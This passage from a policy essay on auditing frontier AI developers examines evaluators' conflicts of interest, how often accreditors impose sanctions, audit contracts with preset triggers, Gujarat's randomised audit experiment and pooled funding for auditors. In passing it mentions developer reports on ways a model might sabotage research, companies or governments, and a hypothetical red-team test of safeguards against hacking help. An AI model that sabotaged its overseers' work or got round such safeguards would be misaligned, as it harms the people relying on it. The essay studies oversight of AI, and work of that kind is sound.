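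But in its 2025 review, its May review and its November review of Anthropic's August report, METR agreed with the company that the risk was low, which may well have been true. In May, METR explained that it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Still, criticising a friend's argument is easier than telling the friend to stop using a model, and METR didn't have to tell Anthropic to stop in any of the three reviews.

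METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that METR depends on strong working relationships with companies and that this influenced its judgement calls. METR let companies withdraw silently, was fairly slow to challenge redactions, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions.

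Leaving out a weak claim is normal editing, but it becomes a bias if an equally weak but flattering claim would have stayed in, and outsiders can't check this. METR stands by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for an admission few assessors would make. The admission suggests that relationships affected what METR omitted more than what it concluded. The omissions still matter to a customer or official who wants to know which of the four companies is most careful.

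It is also unclear which way METR's ties would bias it. Curi reports that critics object to evaluators' links with both developers and effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long worried about AI catastrophes. Friends at Anthropic might make an evaluator too lenient about Anthropic's safeguards, but a shared fear of catastrophe might also make it overrate what the models can do. Leicht points out that many evaluators belong to the same circle as the policy groups that campaign for more evaluation, so opponents can accuse those groups of creating work for their friends.

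If evaluators and developers' safety staff agree about which risks matter, they may also neglect the same risks. Anthropic's 2025 report covered nine ways in which a model might sabotage research, companies or governments. In its review, METR rated Anthropic's case on all nine but commented at length on only a few. Someone who works in consumer protection might have started with users' emotional dependence on chatbots, which was outside the scope of both documents.

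### Shares

Equity is the easiest tie to regulate because it leaves records and people can sell it. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from taking part in Apollo's evaluation of it. METR does not accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. That rule would have excluded the gifts that made up 38% of Transluce's revenue in 2025.

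An evaluator can get round a simple ban on owning shares in a developer by giving them to a relative. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gives his shares to his sister before assessing the company. Nothing in the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 checklist specifically covers this. A rule modelled on the Department's definition of a public member would, because that definition includes siblings.

Shares in a competitor can also create a conflict of interest, since an evaluator who owns part of Anthropic might profit from a harsh report on OpenAI. A competitor can also own part of the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the work. Two American heart associations have a stricter rule for panels that write medical guidelines. A panel member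 with ties to a company whose product competes with one under discussion may join the debate but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

### Past and future jobs

AEF-1 asks whether anyone working on an evaluation is simultaneously employed by the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last week or starts there next month can truthfully answer no.

Bak-Coleman found examples of both kinds of gap. During METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job, and the checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the talks in its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source, but a reader who relied on the checklist would have missed them. The *Frontier Risk Report* credits another METR staff member who had come from OpenAI, but its checklist does not mention the earlier job.

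Many scientific journals set a period within which past work counts as a competing interest. *PNAS*, for instance, counts any competing interest from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. A similar question in AEF-1 would reveal assessors who used to work or consult for the developer.

Rules should be stricter for evaluators in job talks with a developer than for its former employees. Former employees may be biased for or against the company, since some leave with friends and fond memories and others with a grievance, but either way they know where to look for problems. Someone who hopes to be hired has a reason to please the company and little reason to offend it. An evaluator who enters job talks with a developer should therefore stop work on its assessment at once, whatever cooling-off period applies afterwards.

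Developers can influence even people they have not offered jobs. Barnes, who founded METR, has written that many researchers, Barnes included, have felt unable to share honest criticism of AI companies beyond a small circle, partly because of confidentiality agreements and the companies' informal power.

Evaluators also helped write their own rules. METR (2025) reported that its staff contributed to AEF-1. This is probably the closest AI equivalent to colleges governing their accreditors, although colleges are the assessed party and METR is an assessor. Bak-Coleman notes that nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references concern AI, and that the standard does not engage with the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields. That could explain why AEF-1 has no question about recent jobs, which medical and scientific journals have asked about for years.

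### Friends, partners and shared offices

Friendships leave few records, so a rule about them has to rely on what people report. Under its policy, METR asks staff to write down every potential conflict and then consider whether a reasonable outsider who read the full list would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Because this test has no fixed categories, it can cover conflicts that a set of categories would miss. But METR applies the test to itself, and people who know their colleagues are honest may misjudge how a stranger would react.

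A former rule at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was more specific. Staff who investigated grants had to keep a list, updated every year, of relatives, romantic partners, close friends, previous employers, mentors and people they had mentored, wherever a conflict with their work might arise. An evaluator could require the same kind of list. Staff would have less reason to leave out an awkward name because they would make the list before they knew which assessments they would work on. The evaluator could then publish the type of tie without naming the person.

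Assessors may also have ties to the work they assess. METR disclosed in a footnote that a few of its staff had given informal comments, as individuals, on early drafts of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report before METR began its official review. People who helped improve a report may be slower to find fault with it, even if they have no friends at the company.

### Which ties a small field can avoid

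AI companies and safety officials told Curi that AI research has always been a small, close-knit community and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. Both claims are plausible, but they justify some ties better than others.

The same exclusion rule can't cover every tie between assessors and a developer, because it could leave too few people to do the assessment. Suppose an evaluator has 20 qualified people and needs six, the number METR has at Anthropic. If one in five owns shares in the developer, has a partner there or is discussing a job with it, excluding them leaves 16. If the evaluator also excludes former employees and anyone with a close friend at the company, and this brings the total excluded to 15, only five remain. Apart from METR's six, these figures are invented.

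Even in a small field, evaluators can keep ties through shares, partners and job negotiations out of a particular assessment. An evaluator can sell shares in a developer, and one whose partner works at OpenAI can assess a different developer. METR could also move out of a shared research centre, though this would do little to distance staff who now spend their working days inside a developer.

In a small field, audit teams usually can't exclude everyone who once worked for the developer or has ordinary friendships there, but they can disclose these ties and limit what those people decide. Following the heart associations' example, a former OpenAI engineer could explain to colleagues how OpenAI's systems work and suggest where to look, then leave the conclusions to people without such ties.

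Disclosure does little to address shared assumptions, because people seldom know which of their beliefs an outsider would find strange. A better safeguard is to give the same evidence to a second team from another background, such as statisticians or accident investigators, though that team may have ties of its own. Large contractors such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI systems for clients and are further from the AI safety community than METR is, but they may also want to sell other services to the companies they assess.

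## Why accreditors seldom impose sanctions and what AI auditors can impose

Even if a college's reviewers have no ties to it, see everything they need and report that it is failing, the accreditor still has to act on their report. Accreditors have usually asked for improvements without cutting off the college's access to federal money.

### From warning to withdrawal

The regional accreditors agreed on common names for their sanctions in 2014. Flores (2016), in *Watching the Watchdogs*, a study for the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, explains them:

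| Sanction | What the accreditor means by it | Effect on the college |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The college falls short of a standard, but the concern is fairly low | Keeps accreditation and federal aid, and has to fix the fault |
| Probation | The college falls short in a way that seriously worries the accreditor | Keeps both for now, but the accreditor must tell the Department of Education within 30 days |
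| Show cause | The college must prove that it should not lose its accreditation | Keeps both while it makes its case |
| Withdrawal | Accreditation ends | Loses federal grants and loans, which few colleges survive |

Only the last sanction stops the money. An accreditor can also take milder steps than a warning, such as asking a college for extra financial reports or renewing its accreditation for a shorter period.

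National accreditors, which mostly approve for-profit career colleges, had no agreed definitions when Flores wrote. One of them gave colleges 30 days to answer a show-cause order, while the Higher Learning Commission, a regional accreditor, allowed up to a year. Flores describes two colleges that faced serious sanctions in June 2011. Infotech Career College in California came off probation after three months. Mountain State University in West Virginia received a show-cause order, lost access to federal aid a year later and closed soon afterwards.

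### How often accreditors use them

The best official count of accreditors' sanctions is in *Higher Education* (2014), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress. GAO counted the sanctions that accreditors reported to the Department of Education from October 2009 to March 2014, and asked accreditors about gaps in the data. In those four and a half years, accreditors imposed at least 984 sanctions on 621 colleges, about 8% of their members. They put 328 colleges on probation, about 4%, and ended the accreditation of 66, just under 1%.

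GAO then tested whether accreditors were more likely to sanction colleges whose students did badly. It combined measures such as graduation, dropout and loan default rates into one score, then compared the weakest-scoring quarter of colleges to the strongest. Overall, accreditors were no more likely to put the weakest-scoring colleges on probation or withdraw their accreditation than they were for the strongest. Regional accreditors were more likely to do so, but national accreditors were not. Both kinds were more likely to sanction colleges with weak finances.

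The regional result is less reassuring than it looks, because GAO counted probations and removals for any reason. Colleges that lose students also lose fees, so accreditors may have sanctioned some of the weak colleges for financial problems. But GAO found that in fiscal year 2012, regional accreditors cited academic quality slightly more often than finances, in 14 cases against 12. National accreditors cited finances about twice as often as academic quality.

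Less than 3% of accreditors' actions from 2012 to 2021 disciplined a college for poor student outcomes or weak teaching programmes, according to the *Report on Oversight of College Academic Quality by Higher Education Accreditors* by Stig Leschly and Yazmin Guzman of College 101, a nonprofit that researches and campaigns on colleges' results. For regional accreditors, the figure was 1%. The report's summary gives the total as roughly 40,000 actions, but Cooper's *Accreditors rarely enforce student outcomes standards at colleges* gives nearly 32,000 for the same study.

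The 3% figure is a poor guide to how strict accreditors are, because the total includes actions that supported colleges. An accreditor that processed more routine approvals would look more lenient even if it treated bad colleges the same way. The share of colleges disciplined is more useful. The Christensen Institute, another think tank, reports that 11% of the 5,195 colleges in the study faced at least one disciplinary action in the ten years. Cooper, a former consultant for College 101, reports that accreditors disciplined 83 (7%) of the 1,146 colleges that graduated fewer than 40% of their students.

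The colleges with the worst graduation rates were less likely to be disciplined over quality than colleges in general. This probably reflects the types of college that were disciplined, rather than a preference for colleges with low graduation rates. Nearly two-thirds of the disciplined colleges were small ones that award certificates, mainly beauty and barber schools, and students are more likely to finish a short course than a four-year degree. Even so, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that accreditors look for poor results and act on them.

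### ACICS, Corinthian and ITT

ACICS, the accreditor that approved Reagan National University, imposed serious sanctions more often than the regional accreditors but seldom went on to withdraw accreditation. Flores found that it put 16% of its colleges on probation or show cause between 2010 and 2015, compared with 4% for the regional accreditors. Among the sanctioned colleges whose outcomes the Center for American Progress (2018) could establish, ACICS withdrew accreditation from four of 72 (6%), while two other national accreditors withdrew it from 27% and 37% of theirs.

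ACICS was one of the main accreditors of Corinthian Colleges, which ran many of its campuses under the name Everest. ACICS's rules required colleges to keep at least 75% of their students from year to year. According to eLearningInside, a Wisconsin state board found in 2013 that Everest College was keeping 40%, and ACICS took no action. In November 2014, ACICS put two Corinthian campuses on its "honor roll", according to Student Defense's *Statement on One Year Anniversary of ACICS Accreditation Decision*. By then, several authorities were investigating Corinthian, and it was selling and closing campuses, the last of which closed in April 2015. The California Attorney General (2016) later won a $1.1 billion judgment against the company. In comments to the Department's advisers, the Center for American Progress (2016) wrote that ACICS maintained it had made no mistakes over Corinthian.

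ITT Technical Institute lasted a little longer. ACICS ordered it to show cause in April 2016. In August, the Department barred ITT from enrolling new students who relied on federal aid, and ITT closed in September. When the Department withdrew its recognition of ACICS in 2022, BestColleges' *Education Dept. Drops Embattled College Accreditor ACICS* reported that both chains had kept their accreditation despite widespread findings of fraud and dismal graduation rates.

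Most of these accounts come from groups that campaigned against ACICS and chose the worst examples, but that bias doesn't easily explain the order of events. In both cases, government action did the damage that forced the closure, and the accreditor, which was supposed to know most about the colleges, acted late or not at all.

### Why withdrawal is so rare

Withdrawing accreditation harms students as well as the college. A student two years into a degree may have to start again at a college that won't accept their credits, while still owing money on their loans. Accreditors may hesitate for this reason. One accreditor's representative told GAO that policymakers complain that accreditors remove too few colleges, but that local people may be furious when an accreditor does remove one.

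This problem gets worse as colleges get larger. The Department faced the same problem with ACICS, because it could not drop the accreditor without putting federal aid in doubt at all the colleges ACICS accredited. At a June 2016 hearing, the committee that advises the Department on accreditors heard that ACICS's 245 institutions served about 800,000 students (NACIQI, 2016).

An accreditor that withdraws a college's accreditation loses the college's dues and risks a lawsuit, because a college that is about to close has little to lose by suing. Even a hopeless lawsuit costs money to defend. Warnings and probation carry less of this risk, which may be one reason accreditors use them much more.

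Vague standards make it easier for accreditors to put off a decision. The Center for American Progress found that none of the seven regional accreditors clearly defined poor performance or said which results would lead to which action. Ithaka S+R's *Improving Oversight in Higher Education* (2026) still found uneven expectations about how colleges should define, measure and act on student outcomes. Without a stated minimum graduation rate, a college can always argue, sometimes correctly, that its rate is acceptable given the students it admits.

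A college's finances are easier to judge than its academic quality. Accreditors told GAO that there are widely accepted measures of financial health but few of academic quality. One national accreditor employed a full-time financial analyst and had a committee of financial experts. An accreditor with these resources would probably find more financial faults than academic ones.

Yet clearer standards would not have been enough, because a numerical minimum helps only if the accreditor has to act when a college misses it. Everest College was 35 percentage points below ACICS's written minimum. GAO also noted that national accreditors often set numerical standards for student outcomes, while regional accreditors usually let colleges set their own, but only the regional accreditors' sanctions tracked student outcomes.

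Deadlines can fail in the same way. Federal rules give colleges a fixed time to improve before they lose accreditation. The Center for American Progress examined CEHE, a troubled chain of colleges, and concluded that loopholes let an accreditor follow all its rules without stopping the chain until far too late.

### Whether colleges are quietly improving instead

Accreditors explain the low numbers differently. They say they turn away weak colleges at the start and would rather help a struggling member improve than punish it. If so, few sanctions could be a sign of success.

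There is evidence that accreditors press colleges to improve without sanctioning them. Ithaka S+R's *What Commission Action Letters Reveal* analysed letters in which WSCUC, a regional accreditor, told colleges its decisions from 2014 to 2024. In 104 of the 359 letters that renewed or continued accreditation without a formal concern or sanction, WSCUC still required a special visit to check on problems. It asked for improvement on student outcomes in 60% of the 359.

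Only 42% of the unfavourable letters mentioned student outcomes, while 88% mentioned finances. WSCUC evidently notices poor outcomes, but it mostly raises them in letters that do not affect the college's standing. The sample excludes colleges that had lost their accreditation before the researchers collected the letters, so it may understate how severe WSCUC can be.

Showing that the quiet approach works would require checking whether students at colleges that received such letters did better afterwards than students at similar colleges that didn't. The letters alone don't show this, and neither does the fact that most colleges on probation keep their accreditation. A college may leave probation because it has improved or because the accreditor has given up.

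The claim that the remaining colleges are good is easier to test, and the evidence counts against it. The Christensen Institute cites a Wall Street Journal analysis of more than 1,500 accredited four-year colleges. Nearly 350 of them had a lower graduation rate or a higher loan default rate than the average among colleges that the same accreditors had expelled since 2000.

C-RAC (2018), the regional accreditors' umbrella group, reviewed colleges with very low graduation rates and argued that the federal figures are incomplete. This is a fair point about community colleges, because the official rate covers only first-time, full-time students, and many community college students attend part-time or are returning to study. It probably explains some of the worst figures. It doesn't explain GAO's finding that national accreditors did not sanction members with high loan default rates more often,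 since default rates cover all borrowers. GAO found that regional accreditors did sanction such members more often.

Quiet improvement may therefore partly explain why regional accreditors seldom impose sanctions. It poorly explains the record of ACICS, which honoured two Corinthian campuses while several authorities were investigating the company.

### What follows an adverse finding about an AI developer

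An AI auditor has far fewer options than an accreditor. It can refuse to give a clean opinion, publish what its contract allows, or stop working for the developer. Refusing hurts the developer only if somebody, such as an insurer or a large customer, insists on a clean opinion. If the auditor resigns, outsiders learn something from it only if the auditor may say why.

Charnock and colleagues describe contracts with exit clauses, which let a developer keep adverse findings from the public. Readers may then learn only that a review took place. The clauses might persuade a nervous developer to take part, but they take away the auditor's main sanction, publication, when the auditor needs it. METR had better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report*, which it could publish without the four companies' approval.

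Under the published terms of the embedded engagements, the developer decides whether to release, and evaluators cannot delay a release whatever they find. At OpenAI, Transluce can take a disagreement to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can halt a release under OpenAI's 2025 restructuring terms. The committee is part of the organisation being assessed, but this is the closest any of the engagements comes to letting an outsider's finding delay a release.

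Developers' own rules seldom settle what happens after a bad audit result. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of AI companies by a group that campaigns on AI risk, says that their safety frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds and clear authority to decide. The missing thresholds are much like the regional accreditors' failure to define poor performance. If nobody has agreed which result would stop a release, an auditor who finds a bad result can only recommend that the developer consider it.

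### How developers have responded so far

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, is the first large attempt to count what developers do about outsiders' findings. Stephen Casper and three colleagues at the center collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published from March 2023 to August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. Of these, 211 were adverse, were based on evidence about an identifiable model or developer, and could be a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks.

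The researchers judged that 179 of them met their criteria for significant risk. For each, they looked for a public statement in which the company described a specific fix, proportionate to the risk, and credited the finding. A fix could be a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They found no such statement for 154 of the 179 (86%).

Developers may have acted on some of the 86% of findings counted as having no response. The study would count a company as not responding if it repaired a safeguard quietly, or without mentioning who had found the weakness. Companies may keep quiet because announcing a repair can show attackers what to try on models that still have the weakness. If developers had secretly dealt with half of the 154, they would have ignored 43% of the findings, and if they had dealt with nine in ten, about 9%. The study's data don't show which figure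 is closer.

The sample could also make developers look worse or better than they are. Reports may omit findings that an evaluator raised privately and the developer fixed before publication, and they will omit findings that the developer stopped the evaluator from publishing. The study period ends in August 2026, before the engagements that followed the September pledges, so the study provides little evidence on whether evaluators inside a company get more done.

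The figure does show that outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer has acted. An evaluator who also can't tell has no basis for taking a second, more serious step. Governments have not made up for this. The researchers found some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations (2026)* proposes that an IVO send its full findings to both the company and the public body that oversees IVOs. That body could at least ask later whether the company had fixed the problems, but it would still need some power to act if the company had not.

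### Fines that a developer can afford

The Illinois General Assembly has passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a law with penalties of up to $3 million. Its main duties, including a yearly audit from 2028, apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum penalty is 0.6% of annual revenue (about two days' sales) for a company at that threshold, and 0.006% (about half an hour's sales) for a company with revenue of $50 billion.

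Delaying a model by a month could easily cost a developer more than $3 million, in which case the fine alone gives it no financial reason to delay, though bad publicity and later lawsuits might. In accreditation, the penalty is so large that accreditors rarely use it. Neither penalty helps an assessor much when a fault is serious but can be repaired.

### Sanctions with triggers fixed in advance

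A graduated scheme would start with small consequences and move to larger ones if the developer failed to fix the fault. Accreditors already have such steps, but they have often lacked a rule for when to take the next one. The developer and auditor could write that rule into their contract before testing starts, when neither knows whom it will hurt.

In a hypothetical example, a developer claims that its safeguards let through no more than 2% of attempts to get a model's help breaking into computer networks. The auditor will make 1,000 attempts. At a true rate of 2%, about 20 should succeed, but chance might make it 15 or 28, so the contract sets the trigger at 35. If the attempts are independent, safeguards that meet the claim would let through 35 or more less than 0.2% of the time, while safeguards with a true rate of 5% would do so about 99% of the time.

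| Day | Result | Consequence under the contract |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 attempts succeed | The auditor notifies the developer and its board's safety committee. The developer has five working days to dispute the count and 30 days to fix the safeguard |
| 30 | The auditor makes 1,000 new attempts, and 48 succeed | The auditor publishes the result, without details that would help attackers. The developer must limit the model's programming tools to customers it has vetted |
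| 60 | In a third test, 22 succeed | The restriction ends, and the auditor publishes that too |

If the third test had also reached 35, the developer would have had to withdraw the programming tools altogether until the safeguard passed. Most customers could still have used the model for other work. Without a penalty limited in this way, a developer whose model runs in hospitals and banks could argue, as a large college can, that any real penalty would hurt too many innocent people.

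The attempts have to be new each time, or the developer could just block the 70 that worked. The contract should allow only one extension, and only for a reason listed in it, given how CEHE's accreditor managed to keep within its rules. Some faults can't wait 30 days. If the auditor found that outsiders could copy the model's weights, the restriction should start at once.

Fixing the trigger would shift some of the pressure to how successes are counted. An auditor that wants to keep its client and has 36 successes may decide that two of them were not successes. The contract therefore needs to define a success beforehand, and someone who doesn't know the running total should do the scoring.

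Many important findings aren't numerical, such as METR's view that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion. A contract can still specify what happens after such a finding. It might give the developer 30 days to supply better evidence and, if the auditor still isn't satisfied, bar the developer from relying on that conclusion when deciding whether to release a model. The developer could still dispute the auditor's judgement, but it could no longer acknowledge the criticism and then ignore it.

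A developer could also cancel the contract on day 31. The auditor can't prevent this, but the contract can allow the auditor to publish the finding and the cancellation together. After cancellation, only someone outside the contract can enforce the restriction, such as a regulator with the power to order it or an insurer that would otherwise withdraw cover.

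## Who else could pay and appoint the auditor

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has made its more polluting factories submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors needed technical qualifications and could lose their certificates for false reports, and a factory that submitted no audit risked losing its water and electricity. But each factory hired and paid its own auditor, and the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable.

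### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's regulator. Their sample was 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. They picked 233 at random for the new arrangement, which ran for two years, and left the other 240 under the old rules. Four things changed for the 233:

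- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks, repeating a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

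Plants under the old rules paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Properly taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements.

The researchers also ran back-checks at some of the plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the back-checks showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. The auditors were apparently inventing figures that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

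Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. Under the new arrangement, that fell to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more violations at the plants where the researchers had assigned them. The improvement therefore can't be explained by honest firms being more likely to sign up.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new arrangement than at the comparison plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few very dirty comparison plants account for part of this gap, and capping the highest readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts. Those plants faced the greatest risk of punishment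 if a report was accurate. Gujarat's regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the four changes separately, so the effect of central payment alone is unknown. There is some weaker evidence about accuracy pay and back-checks. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just as accuracy pay began, and auditors who had recently had a back-check became more accurate even at plants under the old rules. The researchers doubt that central payment would work unless auditors were also assigned to plants, since plants could otherwise still shop for a friendly auditor.

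An AI version of the Gujarat scheme would be harder to run. A back-checker in Gujarat could sample the same chimney ten days later, but someone repeating an AI test needs the same version of the model, the same software around it and the developer's cooperation. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms working in the first year, far more than could audit a frontier developer. And about 30% of the plants submitted no audit in a given year, despite the penalties, so changing how auditors are hired would not stop a developer from avoiding audits.

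### Why appointment matters more than the source of the money

In the fee model's invented example, an adverse report had a 0.5 chance (*q*) of costing the auditor five years of work at $4 million a year, an expected loss of $10 million.

Suppose a pooled fund pays the $4 million but the developer still chooses the auditor. The developer can switch auditors after a bad report, and the auditor loses the same income as before. Now suppose the developer pays, but an outside body sets the fee, appoints the auditor and decides on renewal. If the developer's complaints prevent renewal only one time in 20, the auditor's expected loss falls to $1 million.

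| Who pays | Who appoints and renews | *q* | Expected cost of an adverse report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer | 0.5 | $10 million |
| Pooled fund | Developer | 0.5 | $10 million |
| Developer, at a fixed fee | Outside body | 0.05 | $1 million |
| Pooled fund | Outside body | 0.05 | $1 million |

If a false clean report had a one-in-ten chance of being exposed, the auditor would have to lose $10 million on exposure, instead of $100 million, for honesty to be more profitable. A small specialist firm might have $10 million to lose.

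Even if an outside body appoints the auditor, the developer can cancel any other work it buys from that auditor. If that work earns the auditor $20 million a year, as in the earlier example, the auditor's expected loss is 0.5 × $20 million × 5, or $50 million. The appointing body would have to reject auditors with such contracts. It would also have to collect the audit fee in advance, or the developer could punish the auditor by disputing the bill.

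The source of the money still affects how much there is, whether it arrives every year and whom the auditor thinks of as its client. The five arrangements below differ on these points as well as on who appoints the auditor.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who appoints | New bias | Whether the money suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee with outside appointment | The developer | A board or regulator | Lobbying of the appointing body | Yes, if the fee covers the real cost |
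| Pooled fund | All developers, through a levy | The fund | Influence of the largest contributors | Yes, from a tiny share of AI spending |
| Public body | Taxpayers, perhaps with industry fees | The government | Ministers' wish for growth or good relations with developers | Depends on yearly budgets and pay scales |
| Philanthropy | Donors | Usually the developer, by granting access | Donors' beliefs and investments | For small teams, while grants last |
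| Insurance | The developer, through premiums | An insurer that the developer chooses | Indifference to losses the insurer won't pay | For ordinary losses but not catastrophes |

### A fixed fee, and the plan for credit ratings

Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, has raised the idea of a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). This is the smallest change of the five, because the developer still pays but no longer chooses the auditor. Congress came close to requiring something similar for credit ratings.

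Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave top grades to many securities built from pools of risky mortgages. The banks that issued these securities chose and paid the agencies. Brookings' *Credit rating agency reform is incomplete* explains that a small number of banks provided almost all of the business, so losing one could seriously hurt an agency. Ratings of ordinary company bonds, which have many issuers, did not go wrong in the same way. An auditor of frontier AI developers is in much the same position as an agency that rated mortgage securities, because it also has few potential clients.

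In 2010, Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker proposed an independent board to choose which agency gives each security its first rating. *Credit Rating Agencies* (Franken, 2013) describes a board made up mostly of investors, such as pension fund managers, who lose money when ratings are wrong. Agencies, banks and academics would also have seats. The board would assign work based on each agency's capacity and expertise and, later, its record of accuracy.

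The Senate passed the amendment, but the final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, weakened it. Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the idea and then create an assignment system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate". The SEC was to use the Senate's version unless it found a better one. It asked for comments in 2011, published its study in December 2012 and held a public discussion in May 2013. Brookings found that, some six years after the Act, the SEC had done nothing more. The duty was still in the U.S. Code in August 2025, under *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings*.

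Some of the obstacles were practical. The SEC worried that:

- a bank unhappy with its assigned rating could hire a second agency and advertise that rating instead;
- some agencies might refuse to join;
- the market might work much as before even if most of them did.

There were also few agencies to choose from. The SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011) estimated that the three largest had issued about 94% of outstanding ratings of this kind. Franken hoped that assignment would let smaller agencies grow, and the head of one smaller agency supported the idea. A representative of Standard and Poor's, one of the three largest, warned that assignment could slow markets and disrupt the flow of capital.

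All of this would apply to AI. A developer that received a critical report from its assigned auditor could commission a friendlier one and quote it to customers. A law could require any mention of the second report to include the assigned auditor's conclusion. The appointing body would also find it harder to judge the accuracy of AI auditors than of rating agencies, because a default eventually exposes an inaccurate bond rating, while a missed weakness in a safeguard may never be discovered.

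Another alternative to assignment was to give rival agencies the data behind a paid rating so they could check it by publishing their own unpaid ratings. This had produced only one or two ratings by the time of the SEC's study. Back-checks of AI audits would therefore need a budget, because few organisations will repeat a rival's work without pay.

The appointing body also has to set the audit's scope, or the developer will keep much of its influence. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the US advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, cites a New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow in scope to change much.

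In Dodd-Frank, Congress let the SEC decide whether assignment was necessary, while the industry had strong reasons to argue for delay. A law on AI audits could avoid this by requiring assignment to start on a fixed date unless the legislature votes to stop it.

### A pooled fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each leading AI company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. At 2025 spending levels, that was roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Anthropic has also said that money for evaluators should come from a pooled or government source.

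This example uses invented figures to show how a levy on six developers might work. Each developer's audit costs $8 million a year, and back-checks add $1 million per developer. The fund spends another $6 million on administration, so it needs $60 million a year. Together, the six developers spend $300 billion a year on AI facilities and equipment, so a 0.02% levy on that spending would raise the $60 million.

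| Developer | AI capital spending | Levy at 0.02% | Cost of its audit and back-checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 billion | $20 million | $9 million |
| B | $80 billion | $16 million | $9 million |
| C | $60 billion | $12 million | $9 million |
| D | $30 billion | $6 million | $9 million |
| E | $20 billion | $4 million | $9 million |
| F | $10 billion | $2 million | $9 million |
| Total | $300 billion | $60 million | $54 million |

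The sums are small for companies of this size. But developer A pays a third of the budget, and if payment is voluntary, A can threaten to leave. If it left, the fund would have $40 million for five audits and administration that cost $51 million. A could use that threat against an auditor it disliked almost as effectively as if it had hired the auditor itself, so the levy has to be compulsory.

A also pays for part of its smaller rivals' audits, which it may resent. Charging each developer $10 million would avoid that, but the charge would be 0.1% of F's capital spending and only 0.01% of A's. A levy on spending seems fairer, although it would raise less in a slump. If spending halved, the fund would have $30 million, enough for its administration and fewer than three audits. At Koivula and Tlaie's higher rate, the same six developers would pay $150 million in the first year, enough to cover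 that year's costs and leave more than a year's budget in reserve.

Collecting the money centrally does not make a fund independent. US accreditors, for example, are funded by dues from all their member colleges, and the colleges help govern them. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, to convene the first members and provide the first money. That might get the fund started sooner, but it would also give the companies a say in the rules when they are easiest to shape. Koivula and Tlaie would also include civil society and give assessors a protected way to report interference. It would be safer still to bar anyone who works for a developer or owns shares in one from the committee that appoints auditors.

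The fund would also become every auditor's main customer, so an auditor that fell out with the fund's managers might have no other source of work. Publishing the reasons for each appointment would help. So would choosing at random among the auditors qualified for a job, though this would help less if only three were qualified.

### A public body

A government can pay for audits from taxes and have its own staff carry them out. A developer can't replace the UK AI Security Institute, for example, with a cheaper competitor. But a developer can still refuse access to a public body that has no legal right to it.

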